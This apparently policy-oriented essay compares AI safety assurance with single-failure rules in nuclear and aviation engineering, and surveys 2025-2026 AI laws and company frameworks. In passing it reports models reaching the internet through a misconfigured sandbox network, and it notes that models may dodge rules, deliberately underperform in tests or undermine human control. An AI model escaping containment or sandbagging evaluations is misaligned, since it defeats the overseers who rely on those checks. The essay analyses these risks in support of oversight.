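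The paper proposes the same combination for AI. Developers would model the whole range of risks, from the first hazard to the final harm, and estimate their likelihood and severity. In one arrangement it outlines, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, and that developers should have to supply deterministic proofs of safety for these harms rather than estimates alone.

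They acknowledge that current AI models make such proofs very difficult. Engineers design a reactor from parts and physical laws they understand, whereas developers produce a model by fitting billions of internal values to data. Nobody can list every credible accident for a system that people use in countless ways and that may gain unexpected abilities. Models can also find ways around rules, and tests cannot safely reproduce some of the worst outcomes, such as humans losing control of AI. The authors therefore call for urgent research into AI whose safety people can verify. They suspect that hard guarantees will become necessary at about the time risk estimates become less reliable, because by then models may deliberately underperform in tests.

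Similar doubts apply to the general methods of safety engineering. The analysis in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) begins with a boundary between the system and its environment. If developers draw it too narrowly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they cannot control. Long also notes that safety arguments usually cover intended use in specified conditions. A single-failure test of AI safeguards also depends on the system boundary, which determines which failures the test considers.

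None of the five fields achieves a probability of literally zero. An aircraft that can climb on one engine will still come down if it loses both. A reactor can withstand a broken pipe and a failed generator, but its core may melt if the second generator fails too. Deterministic rules in these industries guarantee a result only under stated conditions, and designers accept some risk outside those conditions.

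### Is surviving one failure easier than proving safety?

A single-failure guarantee for AI would resemble those conditional rules. Let H be the unacceptable harm and K the number of safeguards that have failed. If the harm cannot happen unless at least two safeguards fail, then:

P(H) ≤ P(K ≥ 2)

A full proof of safety would make P(H) zero. The single-failure guarantee is weaker because two or more safeguards could still fail, so a probabilistic assessment has to estimate that remaining risk.

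A proof can also leave out something that the single-failure test would catch. Suppose a developer proves that its sandbox software never opens an internet connection. The proof assumes that staff have configured the network correctly. Anthropic's models got online in 2026 because someone had misconfigured a network. A second barrier could have stopped them without any proof about the first.

How hard the weaker guarantee is to attain depends on which safeguards remain after one is gone. It looks feasible with isolation, because an assessor can disable the outer barrier and check whether the inner one blocks every route to the internet, then disable the inner barrier and check the outer one. Unknown software flaws could still defeat either barrier, but the assessor does not need to understand the model to run the test.

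Evidence that refusal training and classifiers work is statistical. Suppose a developer wants harmful requests to succeed less than once in a million attempts, and has two safeguards that each seem to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, the single-failure test, which checks each safeguard alone, takes about 3,000 attempts per safeguard without a failure, or 6,000 in total. Testing the one-in-a-million claim directly takes about 3 million, 500 times as many. But the single-failure test shows only that the pair misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. To claim anything near one in a million, the developer would need evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

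The guarantee is hardest to provide when the only remaining safeguard is the model's own good behaviour. The developer then has to show that the model would not cause harm even if nothing else stopped it, which is nearly what the developer was already unable to prove. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

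A guarantee that an AI system can survive one failure is weaker than proof of safety, but easier to achieve, as long as at least two of the safeguards are outside the model. A developer whose only backup is alignment training gets little of this advantage.

Westover (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Under strong pressure to continue, auditors would end up approving dangerous models on the basis of confusing and unprincipled judgments. This objection is serious for risk estimates, as the disagreement between METR and Anthropic over methods illustrates. It is weaker against a test of whether each of two barriers blocks internet access, because the result depends much less on judgment.

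Westover also objects that a test at deployment comes too late and leaves out other dangers, such as a hostile state stealing a company's methods. An assessor could name theft as an unacceptable outcome and apply the single-failure test to the company's security. Timing is a harder problem for either test. Westover wants governments to restrict the use of new models in AI research now instead of waiting for a mature science of risk assessment.

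### What AI laws and company guidelines require

The main AI laws and commitments of 2025 and 2026 require developers to have a safety process, but none of those below requires them to pass a single-failure test or meet a numerical risk limit set by someone else.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a risk target. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to model severe risks, estimate their probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable using criteria fixed in advance. But they write the criteria themselves and may express their estimates in words rather than numbers.

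METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company might write. One of its sample thresholds is a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Reaching that level triggers specific safeguards, such as identity checks for users who want to use the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these definitions and that the sample safeguards may not be enough.

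California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risk and check whether their safeguards are adequate. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't specify the probability at which such a risk becomes unacceptable.

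OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers both sets of rules. The company says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Its thresholds describe what a model can do, and deciding whether a model has reached one also involves "a holistic judgment". An auditor could check that OpenAI made the estimates but would have no number to compare them with. OpenAI has avoided Boeing's mistake in one respect, by treating a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule that out.

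New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a kind of risk test without a numerical target. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

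OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply earlier than these laws, during training. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". 卜 describes the guidelines in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation must cover alignment training, sandboxing and live monitoring. A colleague outside the main effort then looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders review both documents, and any one of them can stop the run.

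The veto means that one leader who remains unpersuaded by the others' reasoning is enough to prevent a mistake. Under the guidelines, training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The guidelines call for several layers of protection around the sandbox, but as 卜 describes them, they do not require each layer to hold by itself or set a limit on the risk.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a review at each step as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. It also reported that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That leaves much less time for a second barrier to fail, but the 35 seconds don't include the time before a person or an automatic rule gives the order.

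The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The reported commitments include neither a single-failure test nor a risk limit. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could still include one or both.
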